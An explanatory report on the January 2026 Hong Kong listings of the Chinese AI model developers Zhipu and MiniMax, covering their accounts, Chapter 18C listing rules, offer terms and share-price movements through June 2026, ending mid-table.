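# Chinese AI labs on the stock market in 2026: Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek

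## The four companies and how a share listing works

Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Zhipu and MiniMax each held an initial public offering (IPO) in Hong Kong in January 2026. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Moonshot has since filed confidentially for a Hong Kong offering, and DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, according to press reports that mostly cite unnamed people.

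### The companies up to the end of 2025

Zhipu, whose legal name in English is Knowledge Atlas Technology, was founded in 2019 and grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to its legal adviser Linklaters (2026). Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* lists chief executive Zhang Peng, chairman Liu Debing and Tang Jie among the co-founders. The company develops the GLM family of models and sells mainly to organisations. About 85% of its revenue came from on-premises installations for large corporate clients, according to Zhou's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*. It raised over 8.3 billion yuan (roughly US$1.2 billion) in eight rounds before its IPO, according to Webull. The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Tencent was one of its backers and that the US government put Zhipu on its export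 control blacklist in early 2025.

MiniMax, based in Shanghai, sells mostly to consumers, many of them outside China. Former researchers from the computer vision company SenseTime founded it in December 2021, according to Wikiwand's *MiniMax Group*. Yan Junjie is chief executive. The company's main products are Talkie (Xingye in China), an app for conversations with virtual characters, and the video generator Hailuo AI. Consumer products brought in 71% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to MiniMax's draft prospectus, and the rest came from developers and businesses. These products had about 1.8 million paying users, who spent an average of US$15 each over the nine months, but Talkie earned more from advertising than from its users. The games company miHoYo was an early investor, and Alibaba led a US$600 million funding round in March 2024.

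Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023 after doing research at Google and Meta and teaching at Tsinghua, according to Sacra. The company's Chinese name comes from Yang's favourite album, Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*, and its backers include Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and the venture firm HSG, Fortune (2026) reported. Moonshot's product is Kimi, a chatbot and a series of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run. Its revenue comes from subscribers and from developers who pay to call the models from their own software. Overseas revenue from developers quadrupled between September and November 2025, according to an internal letter described in South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026), which suggests that it started from a small base. According to the same letter, Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan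 in cash after a round that valued it at US$4.3 billion, and Yang wrote that the company was "in no rush for an IPO in the short term".

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, set up the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2015 (Newsday, 2025) and began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 (Ma, 2025). High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would expand into artificial general intelligence, and DeepSeek followed a month later as a separate research group (Fortune, 2025). High-Flyer paid for the research, so DeepSeek did not depend on venture investors as the other three companies did. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with a cheap reasoning model that rivalled American ones. It charges developers low prices for access to its models.

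### Why model developers need outside money

An AI lab pays for computing and researchers before it has a model to sell, and it is already training the next model by the time the first one earns revenue. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent nearly 1.6 billion yuan on research and development and had revenue of 191 million yuan. Over 70% of the research and development spending went to computing, which alone cost more than five times Zhipu's revenue. At mid-year the company held 2.55 billion yuan in cash and cash equivalents, enough for less than ten months of research and development at that rate.

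MiniMax was in a more comfortable position. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was US$53.4 million, up from US$19.5 million a year before, while its research spending rose from US$138.7 million to US$180.3 million. The ratio of research spending to revenue fell from about seven to a little over three, but the gap in dollars widened slightly. MiniMax had US$1.05 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, and an expected cash burn of US$27.9 million a month, so it could have carried on for about three years without listing.

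The headline losses of such companies can be much larger than their operating losses. MiniMax lost US$512 million in those nine months, but US$313 million of that was an accounting entry. Its earlier investors held preferred shares that they could convert into ordinary ones, and the accounts treated those shares as a debt. As MiniMax became more valuable, the debt grew, and the growth counted as a loss. The entry stops at the IPO, when the preferred shares become ordinary shares. Without it and some smaller items, the loss was US$186 million, which is closer to what MiniMax lost from running the business.

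Investors also have reason to want a listing, because venture funds must eventually return money to the people who invested in them, and a public market gives the funds somewhere to sell their shares.

### A Hong Kong IPO from application to later share sales

The company first hires an investment bank as its sponsor. The sponsor investigates the business and submits a listing application with a draft prospectus, the legal document that sets out the accounts, the risks and the terms of the offer. Normally the public can read this draft immediately. The *Application Proof* of Nuobikan, an AI company in Chengdu, is one such draft and warns that its contents are incomplete and may change materially. In a confidential filing, the exchange reviews the draft before the public can see it.

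The exchange's Listing Committee then holds a hearing to decide whether the application may proceed. A company that passes publishes a nearly finished prospectus with the price and size of the offer blacked out. MiniMax's *Post Hearing Information Pack* is one example. When a company has filed confidentially, outsiders get their first proper look at its accounts in this document, often only weeks before trading starts. MiniMax first applied in June 2025 and began trading on 9 January 2026.

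Before the offer opens, the company signs up cornerstone investors. Each receives a fixed allotment at the offer price, which is the price per share that investors pay in the IPO, and agrees to hold the shares for a set time, usually six months. Cornerstones make a deal safer because much of it has buyers before the public hears the terms. They also reduce the number of shares that can be traded during the holding period. In Zhipu's IPO, they took nearly 70% of the offer.

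The company then publishes the final prospectus and opens the offer for a few days, in two portions. Funds and other institutions, including cornerstone investors, buy in the international portion, while anyone with a Hong Kong brokerage account can apply in the public portion. If public applications far exceed the supply, some shares move from the international portion to the public one. Zhipu's public portion ended up at 7,483,900 of 37,419,500 shares, or a fifth, according to the Chinese-language notice of the results, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *全球發售* (2026).

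The banks usually set the price by publishing a range, collecting orders from institutions at various prices within it, and choosing a price at which all the shares will sell. Caixin Global (2026) reported that MiniMax gave a range of HK$151 to HK$165. Zhipu instead named a single price of HK$116.20.

On the first trading day, buyers and sellers set the price. A jump benefits investors who were allotted shares, but the company receives no extra money, and the jump suggests it could have charged more. The banks may support the price for a short time by buying shares in the market. For Zhipu, they could do this until 4 February 2026, and the company warned in its notice that demand and the share price might fall afterwards.

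Most of the other shares are under lock-up, a period after the IPO in which earlier holders may not sell. Founders, early investors and cornerstone investors can have different lock-ups, so their shares become sellable in batches, on dates known in advance. Early investors with large gains often want to sell when their lock-up ends, and other shareholders may sell beforehand because they expect this.

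Once listed, a company can raise more money through a placing, a sale of new shares to selected investors. A placing can be completed in a day or two because the shares already have a market price, and buyers generally expect a discount to that price. In its July 2026 placing, Zhipu offered new shares at 7% to 13% below the previous close, according to a term sheet described in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). The company receives the cash, but each existing share then represents a smaller percentage of the company.

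### Chapter 18C, H shares and the STAR Market

Hong Kong's main board normally requires a record of profit or substantial revenue, and MiniMax's draft prospectus states that the company could not meet those tests. Both January listings instead used Chapter 18C, a part of the listing rules for specialist technology companies that took effect on 31 March 2023. HKEX's *New Specialist Technology Company Listing Rules* (2023) classes applicants as "commercial" if they had revenue of at least HK$250 million in their latest audited financial year, and "pre-commercial" if they had less. Only revenue from the specialist technology business counts, according to the law firm Howse Williams' *Corporate News Alert*.

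| Requirement in March 2023 | Commercial | Pre-commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected market value at listing | HK$6 billion | HK$10 billion |
| Research as a share of operating spending | 15% | 50%, or 30% if revenue is at least HK$150 million |

Applicants also need experienced outside investors who invested substantial sums at least a year before the application. In effect, the exchange relies on the judgement of professional investors where it would otherwise require profits. At least half of the shares offered must go to independent investors above a certain size, so that investors close to the company cannot set the price among themselves.

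Zhipu's 2024 revenue of 312 million yuan, well over HK$300 million, was above the revenue threshold. MiniMax's US$30.5 million, about HK$238 million, fell just short, so it listed as a pre-commercial company. Founders and certain early investors in pre-commercial companies face longer lock-ups, which can shorten once the exchange agrees that the company has outgrown the category.

Zhipu and MiniMax also differ in legal form. Zhipu is a mainland Chinese company, so its shares listed in Hong Kong are called H shares. MiniMax uses an offshore holding structure, also called a red-chip structure. Its investors own a company registered in the Cayman Islands, and that company owns the Chinese business. Foreign venture funds have long preferred this form. Moonshot also had a Cayman holding company, according to Sacra. Chinese rules on the choice between the two forms changed during 2026.

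The STAR Market is the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. Its shares are A shares, which trade in yuan and chiefly among mainland investors, whereas Hong Kong is open to investors from almost anywhere. The STAR Market, like Hong Kong's Chapter 18C, can admit companies that make no profit. After passing the Shanghai exchange's review, an applicant must also register its offering with the national securities regulator before it can sell shares. When the board opened in 2019, individual investors needed at least 500,000 yuan in their accounts and two years of trading experience, and daily price moves were capped at 20% after a stock's first five days. Hong Kong has no such daily cap. A company may list in both places. Wu and Singh reported in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* that Zhipu has announced a plan to add A shares equal to 2% to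 8% of its share capital.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model developer has 600 million shares after its IPO, and the offer price was HK$100. Its market capitalisation, the share price multiplied by the number of shares, is HK$60 billion. The company sold 60 million shares in the offer, half of them to cornerstone investors. The cornerstone investors' shares and all the older shares are under lock-up. The free float, the shares that can be traded, is therefore 30 million shares, or 5% of the company.

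Revenue last year was HK$1 billion, so the company trades at 60 times revenue. Income in the latest month was HK$125 million, which multiplied by twelve gives annual recurring revenue (ARR) of HK$1.5 billion and a multiple of only 40. Both multiples are correct, but ARR is a company's own measure of current subscription and usage income, scaled up to a year. It is unaudited and assumes that customers who paid last month will keep paying. For a fast-growing company, ARR makes the shares look cheaper than audited revenue does.

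Now suppose new buyers want 6 million shares and, as a simplification, that current holders will sell 1% of the free float for every 1% the price rises. The buyers need a fifth of the float, so the price has to rise 20%, to HK$120. They have spent at most HK$720 million, but market capitalisation has risen by HK$12 billion, and the company is now valued at 72 times last year's revenue, although the business has not changed. With a float of 300 million shares, the same order would have raised the price by 2%.

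Selling lowers the price in the same way. When the cornerstone investors' lock-up ends, their 30 million shares join the float, doubling it to 60 million. If they sell 12 million, again a fifth of the float, the price falls 20%, from HK$120 to HK$96, and everyone who bought at the offer price has a loss.

Zhipu's actual numbers were close to these. Baker McKenzie (2026), which advised the banks, valued the company at about HK$51 billion at the offer price, which implies about 440 million shares. The 37.4 million shares on sale were about 8.5% of that, before subtracting the shares that cornerstone investors had agreed to hold. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) records 215.7 million H shares, about half of the total, so a market capitalisation based on H shares alone would understate the company's value by roughly half.

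## January 2026: how Zhipu and MiniMax sold their shares

Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax followed a day later. The offer prices valued each company at about HK$51 billion, or roughly 100 times its revenue over the latest twelve months. Zhipu's shares rose 13% on their first day, while MiniMax's rose 109%.

### Zhipu's accounts

Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, but its costs grew faster. The figures below are in millions of yuan. The adjusted loss excludes listing costs, share-based pay, and the accounting entry for earlier investors' special rights. That entry also inflated MiniMax's losses.

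| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 | 190.9 |
| Research and development | 84.4 | 528.9 | 2,195.4 | 1,594.7 |
| Net loss | 143.7 | 788.0 | 2,958.0 | 2,357.9 |
| Adjusted loss | 97.4 | 621.0 | 2,465.6 | 1,752.0 |

Most of Zhipu's net loss was real spending. Its adjusted loss was about three quarters of its net loss in the first half of 2025, while MiniMax's was a little over a third in the first nine months. Zhipu's largest cost was research, but it also spent 209 million yuan on sales and marketing in the first half, more than its revenue.

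Revenue in the first half of 2025 was up 325% on a year earlier, as Zhou reported, but from a low base. Only 45 million yuan of 2024's 312 million in revenue came in the first six months. Zhipu books the revenue from an on-premises installation when the customer accepts the system, so the timing of a few large projects can shift revenue from one half-year to another. The five largest customers accounted for 40% of revenue in the first half of 2025, down from 61.5% in 2023.

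The on-premises business, about 85% of revenue, had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 59% in the first half of 2025. Nearly all of its customers were in mainland China, though 11% of on-premises revenue came from Southeast Asia. Zhipu's cloud business, in which customers pay to use models over the internet, had revenue of 29 million yuan and did not yet cover its direct costs. Investors who expected Zhipu to become a large seller of model access were relying on this business to grow.

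Zhipu was further from running out of money than its mid-year cash balance suggested. At the end of October 2025 it had 8.94 billion yuan in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit. It was using up 327 million yuan a month, so it could have continued for about 27 months without the IPO. The net proceeds added nearly a year. These estimates assume no large increase in staff or equipment, which is optimistic because the company's research spending had almost doubled in a year.

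Zhipu listed among its main risks its dependence on outside suppliers of computing power, the chance that a rival's advance would make its models obsolete, changing Chinese AI regulation, and its short record of selling products. It also told investors it would probably pay no dividends in the foreseeable future, because Chinese law requires a company to cover its accumulated losses first.

### The US restrictions on Zhipu

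The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled American goods, software or technology. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) on 16 January added Zhipu's main company and a group of its subsidiaries. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted rule on addition of entities* counts 11 Chinese organisations in the rule, including ten that were Zhipu and its subsidiaries. The stated reason was that their work on AI and semiconductors conflicted with US national security and foreign policy interests.

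Zhipu replied that the blacklisting had no factual basis and that it already had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. A year later, it told investors that the blacklisting had caused no material harm because it had not relied on items covered by the US rules. It expected no such harm in the near future unless Washington widened the restrictions.

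That may be accurate for Zhipu's own purchases, but the company rents much of its computing from others. If its suppliers could not obtain advanced chips, Zhipu would face higher prices or shortages even if it had bought nothing from an American company. The risks from the Entity List and from relying on outside computing therefore partly overlap.

Zhipu had fewer possible buyers than MiniMax because its legal entity, Knowledge Atlas Technology, excluded US persons from the offer. These included people covered by the regulation that implements Executive Order 14105, which restricts American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. MiniMax could sell to large American institutions under an exemption in US securities law.

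### Zhipu's offer

Zhipu first planned to list on Shanghai's STAR Market and began formal preparations in April 2025, but it turned to Hong Kong after the national securities regulator did not respond to its proposal, according to Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Mainland companies also need that regulator's clearance to list in Hong Kong. Zhipu applied for it on 3 July and received it on 15 December. Its public offer opened on 30 December and closed on 5 January.

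Zhipu sold 37,419,500 new H shares at HK$116.20 each, raising HK$4.35 billion before costs. Fees and other listing costs took HK$175 million, or 4%, leaving HK$4.17 billion. The new shares made up 8.5% of the company, which was worth HK$51.2 billion at the offer price.

Eleven cornerstone investors committed HK$2.98 billion, according to Linklaters. Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments* (2025) lists among them the insurer Taikang Life, the fund manager GF Fund and an entity of the investment firm Hillhouse. At the offer price, they bought about 25.6 million shares. Another 7.5 million went to the public portion. That left only about 4.3 million of the original offer shares for all other institutions, although institutional orders were about 15 times the size of the institutional portion.

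Public demand was 1,159 times the supply, partly because the exchange's rules for Chapter 18C companies start the public portion very small. Zhipu initially set aside 1,871,000 shares for it, worth HK$217 million, or 5% of the offer. Demand of 1,159 times that amount is about HK$252 billion, nearly five times the value of the whole company. In a popular Hong Kong offer, many people apply for far more shares than they want because they expect a small allotment, often with money borrowed from a broker for a few days. The multiple shows that many people expected a quick gain, but it does not measure how much people wanted to invest in Zhipu at HK$116.20.

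The strong demand raised the public portion from 5% to 20% of the offer. This gave more shares to people who were free to sell on the first morning of trading.

Zhipu planned to spend HK$2.92 billion, 70% of the net proceeds, on research into general-purpose models. That would last ten months at its rate of research spending in the first half of 2025. It planned to put 10% each into partnerships and investments, general corporate purposes, and the platform through which customers use its models.

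### Zhipu's first day

Zhipu's shares opened at HK$120 but soon fell to HK$116.10, ten Hong Kong cents below the offer price. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Shares Fall Below IPO Price in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) described the drop as a sign of caution about Chinese AI. The shares recovered to HK$126 by late morning and HK$131 by mid-afternoon.

China International Capital Corporation (CICC), the bank in charge of supporting the price, bought 722,600 Zhipu shares near the low, at between HK$116.10 and HK$116.20, according to a filing Zhipu made in February. Its last purchase was on 8 January, the first day of trading, so it bought all of them that day, for about HK$84 million. The price could have fallen further without those orders, though it is impossible to know how far. The shallow dip is therefore weaker evidence of firm demand, because part of the demand came from the bank running the sale.

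CICC could afford to do this because of an over-allotment option, a standard feature of large offers. The bank had allotted 5,612,900 more shares than Zhipu was issuing, equal to 15% of the offer, and some investors had agreed to receive their shares late. If the price stayed low, CICC could buy the extra shares in the market, which would support the price. If it rose, CICC could require Zhipu to issue them at HK$116.20. The price rose, and CICC resold its 722,600 shares during January and early February at HK$190.70 or more, then exercised the whole option on 4 February. Zhipu received a further HK$633 million, and the proportion of the company sold rose to 9.65%.

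Reports differ on Zhipu's first-day closing price. Lv (2026), in *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*, gives HK$130.60, up 12.4%. Wang (2026), in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*, gives HK$131.50, up 13.2%. Each figure matches the market capitalisation reported with it, so neither looks like a misprint. Wang's is very probably the official close, because China Daily updated the article that evening and it includes the day's final index levels. Hong Kong sets closing prices in a short auction after ordinary trading stops at 4 p.m., and HK$130.60 may well be the last price before that auction.

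At HK$131.50 a share, Zhipu was worth HK$57.9 billion. Its shares rose that day while the Hang Seng Index fell 1.17%. Tang Jie, the co-founder and chief scientist, told staff in a letter the same day that the company would soon release its next model, GLM-5.

### MiniMax's accounts

MiniMax had less revenue than Zhipu in 2024, US$30.5 million against about US$44 million, but it was catching up. It had no revenue in 2022 and US$3.5 million in 2023. MiniMax's draft prospectus breaks down its revenue for the first nine months of each year, in millions of US dollars.

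| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye | 13.5 | 18.8 |
| Hailuo AI | 0 | 17.5 |
| Developers and businesses | 5.9 | 15.4 |
| Other apps | 0 | 1.8 |
| Total | 19.5 | 53.4 |

Hailuo AI, the video generator, accounted for about half of the increase. Its 311,000 paying users spent an average of US$56 each over the nine months, while Talkie's 1.39 million paying users spent about US$5 each. Talkie earned the rest of its revenue from advertising.

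MiniMax's gross margin improved from minus 25% in 2023 to 12% in 2024 and 23% in the first nine months of 2025. That was still less than half of Zhipu's, since MiniMax pays for the computing each time a user makes a video or talks to a character. But MiniMax lost money more slowly than Zhipu. Its adjusted loss was about US$21 million a month in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about US$41 million a month for Zhipu in the first half.

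MiniMax's net loss was US$269 million in 2023 and US$465 million in 2024. It spent US$189 million on research in 2024, about six times its revenue, compared with seven times at Zhipu.

MiniMax warned that it might keep making losses and that it faced strong competition. As a pre-commercial company under Chapter 18C, it also had to warn of a higher risk of failure if it could not raise enough outside money after listing. The Star reported at the time of the listing that Disney, Universal and other American entertainment companies were suing MiniMax over copyright. This was a more specific danger, because the case concerns Hailuo, the product that had contributed most to MiniMax's growth. Hailuo made up a third of MiniMax's revenue, and Zhipu faced no claim against a comparable share of its own.

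### MiniMax's offer and the letters W and P

MiniMax's shares first traded under the short name MINIMAX-WP. The Hong Kong exchange adds a W to the name of a company with weighted voting rights, meaning some shares carry more votes than others, and a P to the name of a pre-commercial company. Zhipu was in neither category, so its short name did not include these letters.

MiniMax is a Cayman Islands company with two classes of shares. Class A shares, the kind sold in the IPO, carry one vote each, and class B shares carry more. Class B holders can therefore strongly influence decisions even if they own a much smaller part of the company, and MiniMax warned that their interests might differ from those of other shareholders. Zhipu's founders kept their influence by signing an agreement with their associated entities to vote together, and the group held 30% of the company after the offer. Outside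 shareholders had limited power at both companies, but Zhipu's founders needed a larger economic stake to have the same number of votes.

MiniMax opened its offer on 31 December with 25,389,220 shares at HK$151 to HK$165. The top price would value the company at HK$50.4 billion, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026). KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times* reported that fourteen cornerstone investors committed HK$2.72 billion, among them Alibaba, already a shareholder, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority.

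Unlike Zhipu, MiniMax used an option to enlarge its offer before trading started, separate from the usual over-allotment option. The banks priced the shares at HK$165, the top of the range, and enlarged the offer by the full 15% allowed. The company sold about 29.2 million shares for HK$4.82 billion; Maples Group, one of its legal advisers, reports HK$4.8 billion. A market value of HK$50.4 billion at the offer price implies about 305 million shares before the enlargement, so the offer came to about 9.4% of the company.

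News reports say MiniMax's public offering was subscribed either 1,209 times or more than 1,830 times. The lower figure is based on brokers' loans to their clients. Jiemian News' *MiniMax IPO draws 1,209 times subscription in retail offering* attributes it to Futu Securities and puts the loans at HK$253.3 billion. Yu's *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO* puts the final multiple above 1,830, equivalent to about HK$383 billion of applications for a public portion that began at HK$209 million. Articles published on 8 January that compared MiniMax's 1,209 with Zhipu's 1,159 made public demand for the two offers look about equal, but MiniMax's final multiple was more than 50% higher than Zhipu's.

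MiniMax also had a lower minimum application, at HK$3,333 for 20 shares, compared with HK$11,737 for 100 shares at Zhipu. This helped people with little money take part, but it accounts for little of the total demand, which came largely from people borrowing to make big applications.

Before the offering was enlarged, MiniMax expected net proceeds of about HK$3.8 billion. It planned to use 70% for model research and 20% for developing its products over the next five years, with the rest for general purposes. Liao (2025), in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*, groups the first two as 90% for research and development. At MiniMax's recent rate of spending, HK$3.8 billion would last about 17 months, in addition to the three years it could already fund.

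### MiniMax's first day and the two offers compared

MiniMax closed at about HK$345 on 9 January, more than double the offer price of HK$165, and was worth about HK$107 billion. The banks exercised the over-allotment option in full the same day, according to Tiger Brokers' *MINIMAX-WP (00100) Concludes Price Stabilization Period and Actions*. This raised about another HK$720 million. The share price was so high that the banks had no reason to support it.

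Investors who received shares in the main offer gained HK$5.3 billion from the rise, more than the HK$4.8 billion MiniMax itself had raised. MiniMax could have raised roughly the same money by selling half as many shares if buyers had been willing to pay the closing price for all of them. It is far from certain that they would have been, since only a small part of the company changed hands. The corresponding gain for Zhipu's investors was under HK$0.6 billion.

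The table's amounts and percentages exclude the over-allotment options. The revenue multiple is the company's value at the offer price divided by its revenue over the latest twelve months in its accounts, ending in June 2025 for Zhipu and September 2025 for MiniMax.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day | 8 January | 9 January |
| Place of incorporation | Mainland China | Cayman Islands |
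| Weighted voting rights | No | Yes |
| Chapter 18C category | Commercial | Pre-commercial |
| Offer price | HK$116.20, fixed | HK$165, top of the range |
| Shares sold | 37.4 million | 29.2 million |
| Part of the company sold | 8.5% | About 9.4% |
| Gross proceeds | HK$4.35 billion | HK$4.82 billion |
| Cornerstone investors | 11, for HK$2.98 billion | 14, for HK$2.72 billion |
| Cornerstone part of the offer | 69% | 56% |
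| Public demand | 1,159 times | Over 1,830 times |
| Value at the offer price | HK$51.2 billion | About HK$51.0 billion |
| Revenue multiple | About 101 | About 101 |
| First-day close | HK$131.50, up 13% | About HK$345, up 109% |

The offers valued Zhipu and MiniMax at the same multiple of revenue, even though their businesses were very different. Banks usually price a new company by comparing it with similar listed ones, but no other company that mainly developed large language models was listed. The banks probably used each offer as a benchmark for the other, particularly as CICC worked on both. After their first days of trading, MiniMax was valued at about 212 times revenue and Zhipu at about 115.

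### The other technology listings of that fortnight

Investors were already excited about Chinese technology when Zhipu and MiniMax listed. Moore Threads and MetaX, which design graphics chips used for AI, had listed in Shanghai in December, and MetaX rose 693% on its first day. Shanghai Biren, another chip designer, was Hong Kong's first listing of the year, on 2 January. It raised US$717 million at the top of its price range and closed 76% higher on its first day, according to *AI chip designer Biren’s shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (Cha and Li, 2026). Public demand for Biren's shares was over 2,300 times the supply, a higher ratio than for Zhipu or MiniMax.

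The chip company Iluvatar CoreX and the surgical robot maker Edge Medical listed on the same morning as Zhipu, and Baidu's chip unit filed confidentially for a listing on the day of Biren's debut. Cha and Li attributed the enthusiasm to interest in AI and to Beijing's support for domestic technology. Kenny Ng, a strategist at China Everbright Securities, said Biren had "scarcity value" as the first company of its kind in Hong Kong.

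Biren's debut is one useful comparison for the model developers. Another is the average for large Hong Kong offers. Those that raised at least US$700 million between 2020 and 2025 gained a weighted average of nearly 23% on their first day, according to Bloomberg data cited by Cha and Li. Zhipu's offer was a little below that threshold, but its 13% gain was still modest for such a well-publicised company in that market. MiniMax's 109% gain was exceptional even for that fortnight.

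### Why MiniMax rose more

General enthusiasm for Chinese AI cannot explain the difference, because both companies benefited from it. Biren's debut cannot explain it either, because applications for both offers closed after it, Zhipu's on 5 January and MiniMax's on 6 January. MiniMax's stronger public demand came before Zhipu's shares began trading, so it was not a reaction to their performance. Zhipu's afternoon recovery may, however, have encouraged MiniMax's buyers the next morning.

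A shortage of shares, another common explanation for a sharp first-day rise, does not explain why MiniMax rose more than Zhipu, because fewer of Zhipu's shares were available. Investors other than cornerstones received about HK$1.4 billion of Zhipu's shares, or 2.7% of the company, and HK$2.1 billion of MiniMax's, or 4.1%. Both amounts were small enough for a burst of buying to move the price a long way.

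MiniMax could sell to a wider pool of buyers than Zhipu. American institutions could take part in its offer, but US persons could not buy in Zhipu's. Zhipu's place on the US Entity List may also have discouraged funds outside the US that avoid companies under US restrictions. MiniMax's cornerstone investors included a large Gulf sovereign wealth fund, while the best-known names among Zhipu's were Chinese.

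The businesses also gave investors reasons to prefer MiniMax. It sold to consumers in many countries, its gross margin was rising, and it was losing about half as much money each month as Zhipu. Zhipu relied on large installations for Chinese organisations, which tend to need more staff as the business grows. Wages were the largest direct cost of its revenue in the first half of 2025. However, Zhipu had a higher gross margin and faster recent growth. Investors probably paid more for MiniMax because they thought a consumer business outside China could become much larger. This is an inference from the accounts, and one day's trading in 4% of a company is weak evidence of what investors as a whole believed.

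### The doubts and the answers to them

Poe Zhao, who writes the newsletter Hello China Tech, expected neither Zhipu nor MiniMax to make a profit "any time soon", The Star reported. Zhao argued that profits depended on much cheaper computing and much greater demand to spread its cost. Asked about a bubble, Zhao said there was one, but distinguished it from the risk of a bubble and pointed to the companies' need for capital. Shengyun Lu of LSY Consulting noted that an IPO pays for research but also gives the first investors a way to sell their shares.

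An AI investor told Zhou that the run of chip and model companies listing in Hong Kong might limit support for Zhipu's share price in the near term. The investor thought Zhipu was listing because it was using up cash quickly and its coding models were well regarded. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff on 31 December that AI start-ups could still raise money more efficiently in private markets, according to Caixin Global.

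The companies and their advisers argued that capital would produce growth. Baker McKenzie, the underwriters' law firm, presented Zhipu as a front-runner that would use the money to fund its next phase of growth, and Linklaters described the cornerstone investors' commitments as market recognition of the company. Both firms had worked on the deal and had reason to praise it. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, told Bloomberg Television that the cost of computing for AI development was gradually falling and that model prices would settle once competition had matured.

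Zhipu's accounts show a weakness in Liu's argument. Computing may well have become cheaper, but Zhipu used so much more of it that its research spending rose 86% in a year. Cheaper computing helps profits only if developers stop using the savings to train larger models, and a company that stops may fall behind its rivals.

The case for the offer price therefore depended on growth. The analyst Douglas Kim valued Zhipu at HK$223 a share, nearly double the offer price, on a multiple of 100 times sales, as Wang reported from Bloomberg. That valuation implies yearly sales of about HK$980 million. Kim thus assumed that Zhipu's sales would almost triple from about HK$344 million in 2024 and that investors would still pay 100 times sales.

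The offer price looks less extreme when compared with Zhipu's possible revenue in 2030. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated that the Chinese market for large language models would reach 101.1 billion yuan that year. Zhipu had 6.6% of the market in 2024. If it kept that share, its 2030 revenue would be about 6.7 billion yuan, and the offer price would value the company at only seven times that amount. To reach that revenue, Zhipu would have to grow by about two thirds every year for six years against competitors as large as Alibaba and ByteDance, and it might have to issue many more shares to fund that growth.

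## January to June 2026: why Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices diverged

MiniMax ended its first day of trading worth nearly twice as much as Zhipu. By the end of May 2026, before the June events that drew the most attention, Zhipu was already worth 2.7 times as much as MiniMax. At the close on 22 June, Zhipu was worth about HK$1.07 trillion, more than five times as much as MiniMax.

### The two prices month by month

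Both companies' shares rose steeply until March. Zhipu ended January at about HK$226 and February at about HK$575, calculated from monthly returns published by PortfoliosLab. GLM-5, the model Tang Jie had told staff to expect, came out in February, and Zhipu's shares rose 34% on the day of its release, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. MiniMax closed at HK$486 on 5 February (Google Finance, *MiniMax Group Inc*) and at HK$763.50 on 27 February (Stock Analysis, *MiniMax Group Inc. (HKG:0100)*, 2026).

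The two shares often jumped together. On the afternoon of 18 March, ET Net (2026) quoted MiniMax at HK$1,326, up 28.4%, five minutes after quoting Zhipu at HK$748.50, up 20.4%. At those prices MiniMax was worth about HK$416 billion and Zhipu about HK$334 billion. MiniMax peaked that month at HK$1,330.

MiniMax had lost a third of that value by 17 April, when it closed at HK$859, according to Stock Analysis. It was still at HK$840 on 29 May. Zhipu's share price more than doubled over April and May. It reached HK$1,993 on 29 May before closing that day at HK$1,595.

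Both stocks then fell sharply. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reports that Zhipu closed at HK$1,097 on 12 June, down 45%, and MiniMax at HK$396, down 53%. These percentages are not comparable, because Zhipu's is measured from its intraday high on 29 May and MiniMax's from that day's close. From close to close, Zhipu fell 31%.

On 22 June Zhipu rose as high as HK$2,980 and closed at HK$2,410, according to Caixin's *New Model Propels Zhipu AI’s Market Value to Record HK$1 Trillion* (2026). MiniMax closed at HK$616.50, less than half its March peak. It had gained about 24% that day, against 15% for Zhipu, and 56% since 12 June. Despite this rebound, Huxiu's *同为大模型，为何智谱万亿，Minimax却腰斩？* ("Both make large models, so why is Zhipu at a trillion while MiniMax has halved?", 2026) treats the price as the end of a long decline. MiniMax lost most of the rebound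 within four days. 林 (2026), in *Talk AI｜智谱会是下一个 MiniMax 吗？*, gives closes of HK$427 for MiniMax and HK$2,046 for Zhipu on 26 June, followed by another fall on the 29th and a partial recovery on the 30th.

| 2026 | Zhipu (HK$) | MiniMax (HK$) | Zhipu's market value divided by MiniMax's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day (8 and 9 January) | 131.50 | About 345 | 0.5 |
| 27 February | About 575 | 763.50 | 1.1 |
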